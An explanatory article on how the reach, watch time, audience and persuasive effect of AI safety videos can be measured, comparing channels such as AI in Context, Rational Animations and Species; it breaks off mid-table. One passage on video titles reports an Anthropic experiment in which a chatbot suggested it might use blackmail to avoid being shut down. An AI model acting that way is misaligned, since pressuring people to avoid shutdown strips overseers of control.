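# Measuring the reach, audience and persuasive effect of AI alignment videos

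## What can be measured about an AI alignment video

AI alignment videos are explainers, animations, interviews, short films and clips about the problem of getting advanced AI systems to do what people want, and about what could happen if developers fail. Their makers more often call them AI safety videos. Most are on YouTube, and some are on TikTok and Instagram. A few people were making them in the late 2010s. In 2025 the number of channels and their funding grew, and donors began to ask what the funding achieved.

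In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, an early public attempt at measurement, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) ranked channels by minutes watched per dollar, weighting the minutes by their own quality scores. Several of the creators replied in the comments with corrections, and much of what outsiders know about the channels' budgets and viewing figures comes from that exchange.

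### The channels and their funders

- Robert Miles has made technical explainers about AI safety for about ten years.
- Computerphile is a general computer science channel on which Miles often appears. By his estimate, his videos there account for about twice as much viewing as his own channel.
- Rational Animations is a team that makes animated explainers, with the largest budget of the group at about $4.4 million in total.
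- AI in Context belongs to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Aric Floyd presents its long, cinematic videos, which began in 2025.
- Species, also known as AI Species, is Drew Spartz's channel of long narrated videos.
- Siliconversations is a smaller channel, known in this field for a video that pressed viewers to email their representatives.
- The Inside View is Michaël Trazzi's interview channel. Trazzi also posts short clips on TikTok, many of them cut from other people's interviews.
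- Doom Debates is Liron Shapira's debate and interview show.
- Cognitive Revolution is Nathan Labenz's interview podcast, which earns substantial income from sponsors.
- ControlAI is a campaign group. It built a tool for emailing lawmakers about AI risk and works with YouTubers who send viewers to it.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest funder in Abramovitch and Chen's data. By their count, it gave Rational Animations $2.785 million, and the FTX Future Fund, which has since closed, gave the channel another $400,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, gave Miles roughly $300,000, some of it for work other than videos. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, funds Siliconversations and awarded a $20,000 prize to *Writing Doom*, a 2024 short film by Suzy Shepherd.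 Trazzi raised money through Manifund, a funding platform that Chen co-founded.

### From money to lower risk

A donor who pays for a video hopes that people will start to play it and that some will keep watching. The donor also hopes that some of those viewers will follow the argument, some will change their minds, and a few will then do something that makes a disaster less likely. A commenter named Lucia described much the same steps under Abramovitch and Chen's post, and objected that their ranking dealt with consumption and hardly touched the later steps. Another commenter compared minutes watched to the number of bed nets a charity hands out, when donors care about cases of malaria averted.

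| Stage | What someone could count | Does the creator's dashboard record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Production costs, staff time | No. The figure comes from the maker's accounts |
| Video | Uploads and their length | Yes |
| Views | Counted playbacks | Yes |
| Attention | Watch time, share of the video watched | Yes |
| Understanding | Answers to questions about the content | No |
| Changed belief | Answers from people who did and did not watch | No |
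| Action | Emails to lawmakers, course sign-ups, donations, career changes | Only acts on the platform, such as likes, comments and subscriptions |
| Lower risk | No agreed measure | No |

The dashboard covers an early part of the process. Even measuring a video's cost requires a judgment about how to value unpaid or salaried time. AI in Context's first long video was about AI 2027, a published scenario in which AI surpasses human ability within a few years. Abramovitch and Chen put its cost at $126,000, while *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Chana Messinger, 2025) put it at about $160,000. Both estimates include about $50,000 in direct costs, so nearly all of the difference comes from the value assigned to staff time.

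Messinger, who works on the program, said the team tracked views and watch hours but had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed anyone's behavior. When a reader asked in January 2026 what the team was evaluating for, she replied that it had not yet settled on an end metric.

### Views, minutes and advertising rates

A view is one counted playback, so the number of views can differ from the number of people who watched. Someone who watches twice can add two views, while a family watching on one television adds one. Platforms also differ on when they count a playback. Instagram counts a view each time a short video starts or replays, according to Tubefilter (2025), while TikTok has said less about its method.

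Since 31 March 2025, YouTube has counted a view of a Short, its format for brief vertical videos, the moment the video starts. It extended that rule to every format from 24 August 2026 (YouTube, 2026), so a long video now gains a view when it autoplays because someone's cursor rests on its thumbnail. YouTube keeps the older, stricter count under the name "engaged view", which requires a person to click to watch or stay past the first seconds. YouTube never published the old thresholds and, according to PPC Land's *YouTube counts views from the first frame across all formats* (2026), announced no revision of past totals. View counts for long videos from 2025 and late 2026 therefore measure different things, and nobody outside the company can convert one into the other.

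Other factors also affect the public view count. YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted* explains that the company discards playbacks it judges to be low quality, such as the same video streaming in several windows, and that some plays of a video as a paid advertisement count toward the public total. Ad blockers can lower the count. *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy* (Geerling, 2025) linked a fall in counted views on technology channels to ad blockers that blocked the web addresses YouTube uses to register a view. Desktop views recovered in mid-September 2025. AI safety channels with technical audiences plausibly had the same problem, but a few weeks of uncounted views would barely change the lifetime totals that Abramovitch and Chen used.

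A viewer-minute is one minute of video watched by one viewer, and sixty of them make a watch hour. The average percentage viewed, also called retention, is the share of a video's length that the average view lasts. Messinger reports that the AI 2027 video had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million watch hours. That is 84 million viewer-minutes, or roughly nine and a half minutes per view, which she reports as 29% of the video. This average doesn't show how watch time varied between viewers. It would be the same if every viewer left a little before the one-third mark, or if 29% watched to the end and everyone else left immediately.

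People in this field tend to use CPM ("cost per mille") to mean what advertisers pay per thousand views. YouTube's *Understand ad revenue analytics* defines it more narrowly, as the price of a thousand showings of an ad. In the page's example, a video gets 5,000 views, 1,500 of those views include a total of 2,000 ads, and the advertiser pays $7. The CPM is then $3.50, but the same $7 works out to $4.67 per thousand views with ads and $1.40 per thousand views of any kind. Anyone comparing two channels' CPMs needs to know which of these figures each creator has quoted.

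Spartz proposed CPM as a fairly objective sign of how much influence a creator has over an audience. He estimated that advertising on long YouTube videos is worth roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views, and that short-form views are worth 10 to 100 times less. The measure has some appeal because advertisers are risking their own money. But CPM also varies with the season, viewers' countries and the length of the video. Spartz earned about $7 per thousand views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one, which he attributed to YouTube having time to show more ads. Above all, CPM reflects what an audience is worth to advertisers, who may place little value on a computer science student with no money, even if that student matters a great deal to a funder of AI safety research.

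### Which figures are public

Anyone can look up a public video's views, likes, comments, length and upload date. Google's *Videos* reference page for developers describes how to fetch them in bulk, as Abramovitch did to collect data on whole channels. In December 2021, Google restricted dislike counts to the video's owner.

All the data on attention and audience is in the creator's private dashboard. It shows watch time, average view duration, the points at which viewers leave, and how they found the video, such as through a search or a link on another site. According to YouTube, the audience pages add viewers' age, gender and country, the share of watch time that comes from subscribers, and the other channels that viewers watch. None of these reports covers a viewer's occupation or what the viewer thought about AI before watching.

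Outsiders who lack a channel's private figures have to estimate them, and the estimates can be inaccurate. For creators who had not sent data, Abramovitch multiplied views by video length and assumed that the average view lasted 33% of the video. This gave about 31.6 million viewer-minutes for Miles's channel, but Miles's dashboard showed 46.4 million. Creators can make such estimates unnecessary by publishing their numbers, as Messinger did. Her figures included the share of views that came from outside YouTube, which was 4% for the AI 2027 video and 1.1% for its successor. She took this as a sign that people had shared the first video more.

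YouTube gives creators an estimate of unique viewers, so Chen's remark that they have no data on how many separate people their views represent is a little too strong. YouTube also splits the audience into new and returning viewers, but the split is rough, because someone who watches in a private browser, has deleted their history or has stayed away for over a year counts as new. The dashboard does not show how many minutes any one person has watched across a channel, which was the figure Chen wanted.

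### Why a change after watching may not be an effect of watching

Suppose 100 people apply for a course on AI safety after seeing a video, and 70 of them would have applied anyway. The counterfactual effect of the video, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, is 30 applications, although the organizers recorded 100. Three people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos. They may well be right, but they can't observe the careers they would have had otherwise, and people drawn to that kind of video might have found the subject another way. Messinger thinks YouTube viewers are less likely than readers of the 80,000 Hours website to have come across the organization on their own, so more of what they take away is due to the video.

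Self-selection is a separate difficulty, because people choose what to watch and so an audience differs from the public before the video starts. If 80% of a channel's viewers worry about AI and only half of the public does, the channel may still have changed nobody's mind. Matt Brooks, another commenter on Abramovitch and Chen's post, suspected that people who sit through a 30-minute video about AI alignment are mostly convinced already. Michael Dickens suggested a crude correction, which is to count only the views above a channel's usual number as new people. If a channel usually gets 10,000 views and one video gets 100,000, the other 90,000 would count as new. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but some of those 90,000 may already follow other channels on the same topic.

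Asking people directly introduces the demand effect, in which participants change their answers because they guess what the researcher hopes to find. Martin Percy, who makes interactive video workshops about AI, asks participants at the start and again at the end how important the AI revolution is. On average, about 10% rank it with the evolution of humans at the start, and about 40% do at the end. Some of that increase presumably comes from learning, but some may come from participants guessing the answer Percy hoped for, since he asked the same question twice in a workshop on the importance of AI.

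### Three ways a video can matter

Chen listed three ways an AI safety video can have an impact: it can introduce people to the topic, convince them to take an action such as changing careers or donating, or inform people who already work in the field. He thought short-form video was relatively better at introducing people to the topic and worse at the other two. A few days later, Trazzi (2025) drew on this list in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* and argued that creators with such different aims should not be ranked together.

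For introductions, the number of people matters more than the number of minutes, because a newcomer's first minute probably does more than a regular viewer's hundredth. Brooks said he would rather have 20 million people watch 25 seconds each on TikTok than 500,000 watch half an hour of Cognitive Revolution, though the latter adds up to nearly twice as many viewer-minutes. The natural measures are counts of unique and new viewers, and surveys of what the public has heard of. But a viewer who is new to a channel may already know the topic. Trazzi's impression is that people who watch AI safety content on YouTube tend to subscribe to all the channels. If so, adding up the channels' audiences counts the same people several times.

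Trazzi considers viewer-minutes the wrong measure for videos that aim to prompt action. He would instead count the actions traced to a video's call to action, a request that viewers do something specific, and divide them by views to get an action rate. The Siliconversations video about emailing representatives led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. A Rational Animations video made with ControlAI had 1.4 million views but, as Trazzi understood from people at both organizations, led to far fewer emails. Ranking the two videos by views would therefore reverse their order by action rate. Trazzi admitted that his own measure could be short-sighted, because a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years and is harder to trace to the video than an email sent within days.

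Large audience figures are almost useless to a funder judging videos made for people already in the field. Trazzi puts technical podcasts such as Cognitive Revolution and The Inside View in this category. An audience of a few thousand could include a good share of the researchers an interviewer hopes to reach, while an audience of a million could include hardly any. The obvious way to measure this reach is to ask researchers what they watch and whether they have used it.

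One video can also work in more than one of these ways. Trazzi says that an interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who is pessimistic about controlling AI, led many people to sign up with PauseAI, a protest group, although he sees podcasts mainly as a source of information for specialists. Several videos can also contribute to the same result. Trazzi came to understand the AI 2027 scenario by listening to a podcast interview with two of its authors, reading the text, watching the Species video and then the AI in Context one, and finally cutting clips from other interviews. Each of those channels could count him as a viewer, but he could not easily say how much he learned from any one of them.

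## Views, watch time and retention

Messinger gives some of the fullest public viewing figures in this field, for AI in Context's first two long videos. *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, which is about AI 2027, came out in mid-2025. *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one*, which the team calls the MechaHitler video, followed in October. It is about the day in July 2025 when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler. Messinger dates the view counts to December 2024, evidently a slip for December 2025, since neither video existed a year earlier.

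| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | about 1.4 million | about 419,000 |
| Average percentage viewed | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| New subscribers per 1,000 views (calculated) | 22 | 19 |
| Minutes per view (calculated) | 9.4 | 9.3 |

The last row is watch time divided by views. For the AI 2027 video, this gives 9.4 minutes, which agrees with the reported retention of 29%. Together, the two figures imply that the video is about 33 minutes long, and the team was aiming for roughly 35 to 40.

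The figures for the MechaHitler video are inconsistent. Its last chapter starts at 38:50, according to Summyt's automatic summary, *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one*, so an average view of 35% would last at least 13.6 minutes. Mihkel Viires, a reader of Messinger's post, gave the average as about 13.5 minutes, presumably by the same multiplication. At 13.6 minutes each, 2.7 million views would total about 612,000 watch hours, but Messinger reports 419,000.

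Part of the gap may come from how YouTube calculates the average. YouTube's *Get an overview of channel performance* defines average view duration as the minutes watched "among those who stayed to watch". Playbacks that end almost at once might therefore count as views but be left out of the average. In that case, about 1.85 million of the 2.7 million views would have come from people who stayed. But the AI 2027 video should then have a similar gap, and it has almost none. Messinger warned that she had drafted parts of the post with a language model and that some mistakes might remain, so one of the three numbers could be wrong.

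The discrepancy affects how the two videos compare. Messinger counts the MechaHitler video's higher retention in its favor. But dividing watch hours by views gives about the same average watch time for both videos, which is only about 24% of the second video's length.

It is also hard to define good retention. Messinger compared her numbers with benchmarks from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which gave 40% to 50% as a solid average for long videos. That seemed far too high to her. Two other videos from 80,000 Hours, based on its articles about AI and biosecurity, averaged 23.3% and 34.8%.

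Messinger wrote in December that views of both videos had "very much tailed off", but people kept watching. When *New Video* announced the channel's third long video in 2026, the first had recently passed 10 million views and the second 3 million.

### Retention and length

Trazzi said in his replies to Abramovitch and Chen that his most viewed podcasts average about 12% retention, while a successful 12-minute video of his, with 40,000 views, averaged about 40%. Spartz, whose videos mostly fall between those lengths, told Abramovitch that 30% to 35% was realistic for Species, after Abramovitch had guessed 50%.

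A long video can have a lower retention percentage than a short one and still be watched for longer. The average view of a two-hour interview with 12% retention lasts more than 14 minutes, while that of a 12-minute video with 40% retention lasts just under five. Retention is therefore most useful for comparing videos of similar length, and a single assumed rate will misstate the watch time of a channel whose videos are unusually long or short. Trazzi objected to Abramovitch's assumed rate of 33% for this reason, because he thought it made the watch time of podcasts look about three times as high as it really was.

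Minutes per view vary a good deal even among ordinary YouTube videos. Trazzi reported 87,000 views and 2,600 watch hours, or 1.8 minutes per view, for his video about a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind. Ethan Nelson, a YouTuber who covers AI for business and was seeking funding for videos on AI risk, reported 883,697 views and 32,900 watch hours, or 2.2 minutes per view, in Manifund's *Scaling public understanding of AI alignment and existential risk*. The average view of either AI in Context video was more than four times as long as Nelson's average.

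Short clips lose most of their viewers quickly. Trazzi's most viewed TikTok, a clip of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had 1.4 million views by September 2025. TikTok reported that 15.5% of viewers, about 217,000, watched the whole clip. Trazzi also quoted figures showing that 18% were still watching at the halfway point and 10% at the end. He did not explain why the two completion figures differ, and TikTok may calculate them on different bases. More than four-fifths of viewers had left by halfway, and on either completion figure most of the rest stayed to the end.

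Trazzi cited these numbers in an argument with Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher. Nanda pictured TikTok users scrolling idly and watching a bit of each clip without properly engaging with any of it. Trazzi replied that most of the viewing time came from people who watched to the end, and that 11,000 people had followed his account after seeing the Schmidt clip. That is about 0.8% of the clip's views. Trazzi gave the figure as 5% of the people who finished, which assumes that every new follower had watched the whole clip. He added that six of his ten most viewed clips were longer than a minute, and that clips of 10 to 20 seconds got few views. Both men could be right, since the same clip can have a million idle viewers and 200,000 attentive ones.

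### Channel totals

In September 2025, Miles reported that his channel had a lifetime watch time of 773,130 hours. The AI 2027 video had nearly twice as much by the end of that year.

Miles could only estimate the viewing of his videos on Computerphile. He had Claude adapt Abramovitch's script to a list of his Computerphile appearances, leaving out some that weren't really about AI. The script returned about 97 million viewer-minutes, or 1.6 million hours. This estimate is rough, because the script's estimate for Miles's own channel had been about a third too low. He also calculated a total of about 75 million minutes, which excludes the videos he made before he had funding.

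Rational Animations had 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million views across 118 videos on 17 August 2026, according to OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*. Another analytics site, vidIQ (2025), listed 351,000 subscribers in April 2025, so the channel's subscriber count grew by about a third in 16 months. The August view count is a useful baseline because YouTube loosened its rule for counting views of long videos a week later.

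Much of the Rational Animations total, however, comes from videos that have little to do with AI. The channel's most viewed video, with 5.5 million views, is about Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical simulation. OutlierKit's software sorted 48 of the channel's videos by topic and placed only 16 under AI safety. Most of the others were on subjects such as philosophy, effective altruism and the search for alien civilizations. Shorts accounted for 27% of all views. Measuring how much AI safety material the channel's audience has watched would require adding up the figures for the relevant videos.

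Abramovitch and Chen's ranking credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, but Trazzi pointed out that this was the total for the institute's whole channel. The podcast episodes had about 1 million views, and three videos about nuclear war and autonomous weapons accounted for roughly 12 million of the rest.

### How unequal the results are

Those three videos had about 70% of the channel's views, and views are just as unevenly spread elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' older channel, which is separate from AI in Context, had 9.9 million views across 451 videos in September 2026, according to OutlierKit's *80,000 Hours YouTube channel analysis*. The AI 2027 video alone had passed that total several months earlier.

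ControlAI has also drawn far more views through other channels than on its own. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that the videos on ControlAI's channel drew just over 8,000 views in total during 2025 and early 2026. One video that it paid another channel to make had 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored had 1.8 million. The partner channels already had large audiences, so the higher view counts are weak evidence that their videos were better.

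Views are spread no more evenly among short clips. In the two weeks from 10 August 2025, Trazzi's clips drew 2.6 million views across TikTok and YouTube, 1.2 million of them for the Schmidt clip. The other two clips he highlighted had 109,000 and 68,000. In his Manifund funding appeal, *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel to reach tens of millions*, he told donors that most of the value comes from the few clips that take off, which makes the others look expensive. Spartz wrote in the same discussion that a video 10% better than its competitors might get ten times as many views. Nobody can measure whether one video is 10% better than another, so his comment is best read as a description of how uneven the results are.

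When results are this uneven, past figures are a poor guide to the next video. The AI in Context team expected its first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, and by December 2025 it had nearly 180 times the upper figure. Early views didn't predict later totals well either. A colleague of the team, replying to a comment on Messinger and Floyd (2025), *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, noted that the first video had 7,000 views after eleven and a half hours and the second had 9,800. Yet the second ended the year with less than a third of the first one's views.

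Messinger and Floyd had called the first result "lightning in a bottle" and expected the next to fall well short of it. It did, but its 2.7 million views still far exceeded their original hopes. Dickens suggested that anyone ranking channels should adjust for this statistically by giving less weight to a channel's average when it rests on only a few videos. In September 2025, that adjustment would have lowered the estimate for AI in Context, which had published one full-length video, and barely changed the estimate for Miles's channel, which had a long record.

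### Topic, story and packaging

Messinger's first explanation for the success of the AI 2027 video is the topic, which she thinks does well by default. A BBC World Service video about AI 2027 did unusually well for the BBC, and one by the science YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan got 8.1 times her average views. This is decent evidence, because the presenters, styles and audiences were all different. But Messinger was explaining a success after the fact, and could easily have missed AI 2027 videos that got few views.

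She also credits the video's cinematic look, presenter and storytelling. The team chose the MechaHitler incident partly to test whether high production values and storytelling would work again with a script they had developed themselves. The result was encouraging, but the second video changed the topic and kept almost everything else the same, so it could not show which factors were responsible.

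High production values are not enough by themselves to reach a wide audience. SciencePetr, a channel run by a former producer of the science channel Veritasium with experienced editors and animators, gained about 40,000 subscribers in a few months, but its funding appeal on Manifund, *AI safety YouTube channel*, names distribution as the main risk. The videos reach existing subscribers, but YouTube does not suggest them to other viewers.

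Outside promotion had mixed results for AI in Context. 80,000 Hours announced the first video in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people, which supplied many of the early viewers. The share of people who clicked on the video when YouTube showed it to them then rose over time. Messinger takes this to mean that the video looked more appealing to strangers on YouTube than to the newsletter's readers. Hank Green, one of the best-known science presenters on YouTube, endorsed the second video and urged his followers to watch it twice. Messinger saw no clear increase in views afterwards, though many commenters said they had subscribed because of him.

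Titles and thumbnails come first, because people have to click on a video to watch it. Spartz told an audience of creators in Berkeley about a Species video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper, and the video later reached 10 million views.

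This is more informative than most comparisons between videos because only one word of the title changed and the content stayed the same. But it is a single case reported by the creator, and no comparison group kept seeing the old title. YouTube sometimes begins recommending a video long after its release, so some of the rise might have happened anyway. Spartz presumably also tells this story because the effect was so large, and creators have less reason to mention title changes that did nothing.

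YouTube offers a tool that avoids part of this problem. A creator uploads several thumbnails or titles, YouTube shows them to different viewers over the same period, and the creator keeps the one that performs best. Messinger called repeated testing of this kind crucial to the AI 2027 video, and the team kept changing titles and thumbnails for weeks after each release. She did not say how many views the changes added. Even a well-run test only measures which title or thumbnail gets people to watch, and the winner may attract a different audience from the one the maker intended.

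Without such a test, it is easy to read too much into a pattern. In *electroswing's shortform*, a viewer looked at eight Rational Animations videos from the previous year and found that the three least viewed all had cartoon dogs or cats in their thumbnails, while the other five had none. If thumbnails made no difference, the chance of the three videos with animals ranking last would be 1 in 56. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a viewer might have noticed a pattern in many other features, such as the topic, length or colors. Electroswing sensibly went on to recommend making more versions and testing them.

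### Paid promotion

Creators can also buy views, because YouTube counts some advertising plays in its public total. According to Trazzi, several of the podcasts in Abramovitch and Chen's ranking had bought views this way, and some of their makers are quite open about it. Abramovitch named Cognitive Revolution as one that buys views.

Bought views tend to be short, typically about 15 seconds according to Abramovitch and Chen. Suppose 10,000 people find a video on their own and watch for ten minutes on average, and its maker then buys another 10,000 views of 15 seconds each. The view count doubles, but total viewing time rises by only 2.5%, from 100,000 minutes to 102,500, and average view duration falls from ten minutes to about five. Anyone who can see the watch time will notice something odd, but outsiders usually see only the view count.

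Trazzi suggests that outsiders can check whether a video was advertised by dividing its likes by its views. He reasons that people who are shown a video as an advertisement rarely like it. His example is a podcast episode with 20,000 views and 50 likes. He considered its ratio of 0.25% to be 20 to 40 times too low for a video that had not been promoted. That implies a normal ratio of 5% to 10%, which seems high, since the two AI in Context videos had ratios of 4.1% and 5.8% and both were popular with their viewers.

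The test works best on very heavily promoted videos. If 4% of ordinary viewers like a video and nobody who is shown it as an advertisement does, the ratio drops to 0.25% only when about 94% of the views are bought. If half were bought, the ratio would be 2%, which plenty of unpromoted videos might have. Trazzi's own hunger strike video had 900 likes from 87,000 views, or about 1%, and his breakdown of its costs includes no advertising. A very low ratio is therefore a good reason to ask the creator about promotion, though a video with an ordinary ratio may also have been promoted.

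When asked, creators sometimes disclose what share of their views came from promotion. Trazzi reviewed a funding request for *Making God*, a documentary about AI risk, and questioned its makers' claim that their earlier work had received more than 60 million views in nine months. One of them had told him that about half the views of a previous film came from promotion, and he asked for the rest of the total to be split into paid and unpaid views.

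Abramovitch doesn't think promotion distorts the results, provided that advertising is counted in a video's cost. Chen agreed that paying to distribute a video can be as reasonable as paying to make one. Nanda said he would be "pretty shocked" if viewers reached through advertisements were as valuable as other viewers, because they had not chosen to watch and might have very little interest. Chen accepted that they would usually be less engaged, but thought that advertisements might still be a good way to reach people who had never heard of the subject. Either way, anyone comparing two channels needs separate figures for paid and unpaid views.

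### Why views don't add up to people

Trazzi called his TikTok project "Grow An AI Safety Tiktok Channel To Reach Ten Million People". The proposal's target was 6.5 million to 10 million views by the end of 2025, which is a much easier goal than reaching that many people. He planned to post one to three clips a day, so a regular viewer could account for dozens of views in a month. By early September, he had 18,000 followers on TikTok. If all of them had watched two clips a day for a fortnight, they would have produced about 500,000 of the 1.2 million views he reported there for the two weeks to 7 September. Their actual share was surely smaller, since TikTok doesn't show followers every clip, but it can't be calculated from the view count. He also posted on YouTube, where some of the same people may have contributed to another 1.2 million views.

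Subscriber counts are a little easier to interpret, because an account can subscribe to a channel only once. Rational Animations had 470,000 subscribers in August 2026. Species had more than 300,000 that April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and AI in Context had gained about 247,000 from its first two videos by December 2025. Together, the channels had somewhere between 470,000 separate subscribers, if everyone who followed the smaller two also followed Rational Animations, and just over a million, if no account followed more than one. The number is toward the lower end if Trazzi is right in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* about how much these audiences overlap, but he relied on conversations with viewers, and none of the three channels has published data on the overlap.

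A view count doesn't set a lower limit on the number of people who watched, because one person can add any number of views. YouTube's estimate of unique viewers would narrow the range of possible audience sizes for a single channel, but not for several channels that share an audience.

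## Who watches and what they write in the comments

Creators have published much less about who their viewers are than about how many views they get. YouTube and TikTok show them the age, gender and country of their audience, but few publish these figures. Anyone can read the comments under a video, but only a very small part of its audience writes them.

### Age, gender and country

In a reply to Abramovitch and Chen, Trazzi said that about 33% of his TikTok audience was in the United States, and more than half was in the US, the UK, Australia and other high-income countries. He also said that 88% were over 25 and 61% were over 35. He posted these figures because he thought Abramovitch had assumed that people who watch short clips are young and have short attention spans.

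The figures are a good answer on age, since only about one viewer in eight was 25 or younger. Some ages may be wrong, because TikTok presumably takes them from the birth dates people enter at sign-up. Trazzi also saw no reason to think his TikTok viewers were less valuable than Species viewers. He may be right, but he had no matching figures for Species. Abramovitch replied that short videos still had a far less valuable audience.

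Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, has an audience that is about 70% women, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Her viewers include people in East Africa, the UK, the US and the African diaspora, and she thinks they might not otherwise hear from the AI safety community. She mostly discusses AI in relation to work. Oganah took part in an eight-week fellowship for experienced creators, during which they had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society.

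One advantage of paying an established creator like Oganah is that the funder knows roughly who her audience is before she makes the video. But her audience figure describes the whole account, and TikTok may show a video about losing control of AI to a different mix of people than a video about jobs.

Messinger wrote that 80,000 Hours had no good data on who watches AI in Context, presumably meaning data that YouTube's dashboard leaves out. In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, Messinger and Floyd wrote that they wanted to reach thoughtful people who had been following AI's progress lightly and weren't sure what to think of it. Such people would be hard to identify from the dashboard, so a researcher would have to ask viewers directly how closely they follow AI and what they think of it.

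Under the same announcement, a reader asked how the team decides what background to assume and how alarming to sound, given that most people have seen little discussion of AI risk. That is hard to answer without knowing who is watching. In September 2025, Messinger said the team wasn't yet focusing heavily on reaching the right audience, because it first wanted to find out whether it could make good videos.

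Messinger's retrospective identifies a few viewers. The channels of the musician Jacob Collier and of Ali Abdaal, a YouTuber with 6.5 million subscribers, subscribed to AI in Context. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, gave good feedback on the AI 2027 video. Someone who interviews important people told the team that AI 2027 was the one thing that had gotten their attention. So the video, or at least its subject, reached some influential people. But creators are much more likely to notice a famous viewer or to hear from a friend, and she notes that the team already knew Abdaal.

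### What advertisers pay for an audience

Without better data, some creators have used advertising rates to judge how valuable their viewers are. Spartz, who suggested the idea, put the usual CPM for long YouTube videos at $3 to $10. Trazzi then found that his own averaged $14.80. He quoted figures from a website that would put this average above the 97.5th percentile in the UK and close to it in the US, and took this as evidence that his YouTube audience was valuable.

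The two creators were probably using different measures. Trazzi's figure is a "playback-based" CPM, which counts only views that include an ad, while Spartz described his range as a price per thousand views. If 30% of the views on Trazzi's channel included an ad, for example, $14.80 per thousand views with ads would be $4.44 per thousand views of any kind, which is in the lower half of Spartz's range. Trazzi did not give the share of his views that included ads, so readers cannot convert his figure exactly.

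For individual videos, Spartz wrote that he "made" $4 to $7 per thousand views, which suggests money he received after YouTube took its share. A CPM is what the advertiser pays before YouTube takes its share, so this is another mismatch. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that advertisers value Trazzi's viewers more than Spartz's.

Sponsorship may be a better guide to a creator's influence. Spartz estimated that sponsors pay five to ten times the ordinary advertising rate, so a video with a million views might bring in $30,000 to $70,000. Sponsors can often trace sales to a particular video, for example through a discount code, and will stop paying if viewers ignore the creator's recommendation. Spartz thought it reasonable to expect more sales from a long video with a million views than from a short one with 100 million, but this was his judgment as a creator and he gave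 no sales figures.

Even a perfectly measured advertising rate would reflect what viewers are likely to buy, so it can be high for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If companies selling programming tools compete to reach software developers, they will raise advertising rates on a technical podcast, whether or not its listeners are interested in alignment. Rates also depend partly on where viewers live, so they could be low for an audience like Oganah's even if she is right that nobody else in the field is reaching it.

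Abramovitch had considered using CPM himself. He pointed to Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host whose listeners include billionaires and talented college students, and whose sponsors pay a lot. A funder might want that audience too, but the sponsors are presumably paying more for the billionaires than for the students, and a funder looking for future researchers might prefer the students. Abramovitch and Chen's cost model uses a separate, subjective score for audience quality, which Abramovitch described as comparable to CPM but not directly correlated with it.

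### Viewers who already agree

Many of the channels share guests and material, so they are likely to share viewers too. Trazzi's second most watched video is an interview with Miles. Labenz reposted Trazzi's interview with Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, on Cognitive Revolution. Abramovitch believes that many of Miles's viewers first found him on Computerphile. This sharing introduces each channel to new people but also increases the number who watch both.

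Outsiders could use comments to roughly estimate how much the audiences of two AI safety channels overlap. Each public comment comes from an identifiable account, and researchers can download comments in bulk. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026), a study of educational videos, collected each comment's text and an anonymized identifier for its author. With the same data for both channels, a researcher could count the accounts that had commented on both. This count would miss people who watch both channels and comment on only one. But commenters are probably keener than the average viewer and more likely to follow several channels, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

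Dickens asked how much of the viewing was "preaching to the converted". Creators and commentators disagree about whether that would be bad. Brooks counted it against Cognitive Revolution because he thought many of its viewers were already taking action or just enjoyed the show. He guessed that one more episode might introduce the idea to about a thousand new people. Nanda guessed that many viewers of Trazzi's YouTube channel were already interested in AI safety, but he thought this made the audience more valuable.

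Abramovitch agreed with Nanda, saying that people often engage with the ideas of effective altruism, the movement that provides much of this funding, for one to three years before making a major career change. If so, a viewer's later hours matter as well as the first, and a committed audience is a drawback mainly for videos meant to introduce the topic.

Recommendation systems may also show a channel's videos to people it could not reach on its own. Brooks argued that someone who watches a one-minute clip will start to see more videos from that channel and others like it. He thought basically nobody acts on a single video, even a good half-hour one, and that much of a clip's value might come from changing what its viewers see next. This seems plausible, but he had no data on what people's feeds showed them afterwards.

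The AI 2027 video is better evidence that a video can reach people on YouTube who don't already know its makers. 80,000 Hours announced it to roughly 500,000 newsletter subscribers in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025). Even if all of them had watched once, they would account for under 6% of the video's 8.9 million views. The channel, AI in Context, was also new and had few subscribers, and only 4% of views came from outside YouTube. Most viewers must therefore have found the video on YouTube itself, and most were probably new to 80,000 Hours.

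The viewers weren't necessarily new to AI risk. YouTube bases recommendations partly on what people have watched before, so many of them may have just seen another channel's video about AI 2027. Sponsoring a general science channel is a more direct way to reach newcomers, because its audience came for other subjects. Hank Green, who made a paid post with ControlAI for SciShow, said in a written statement quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned toward thinking it silly to believe AI would kill everyone. His regular viewers probably include many people who agree.

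### Likes, praise and complaints

The two AI in Context videos drew tens of thousands of comments. Messinger has published the totals and a summary of what people wrote.

| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
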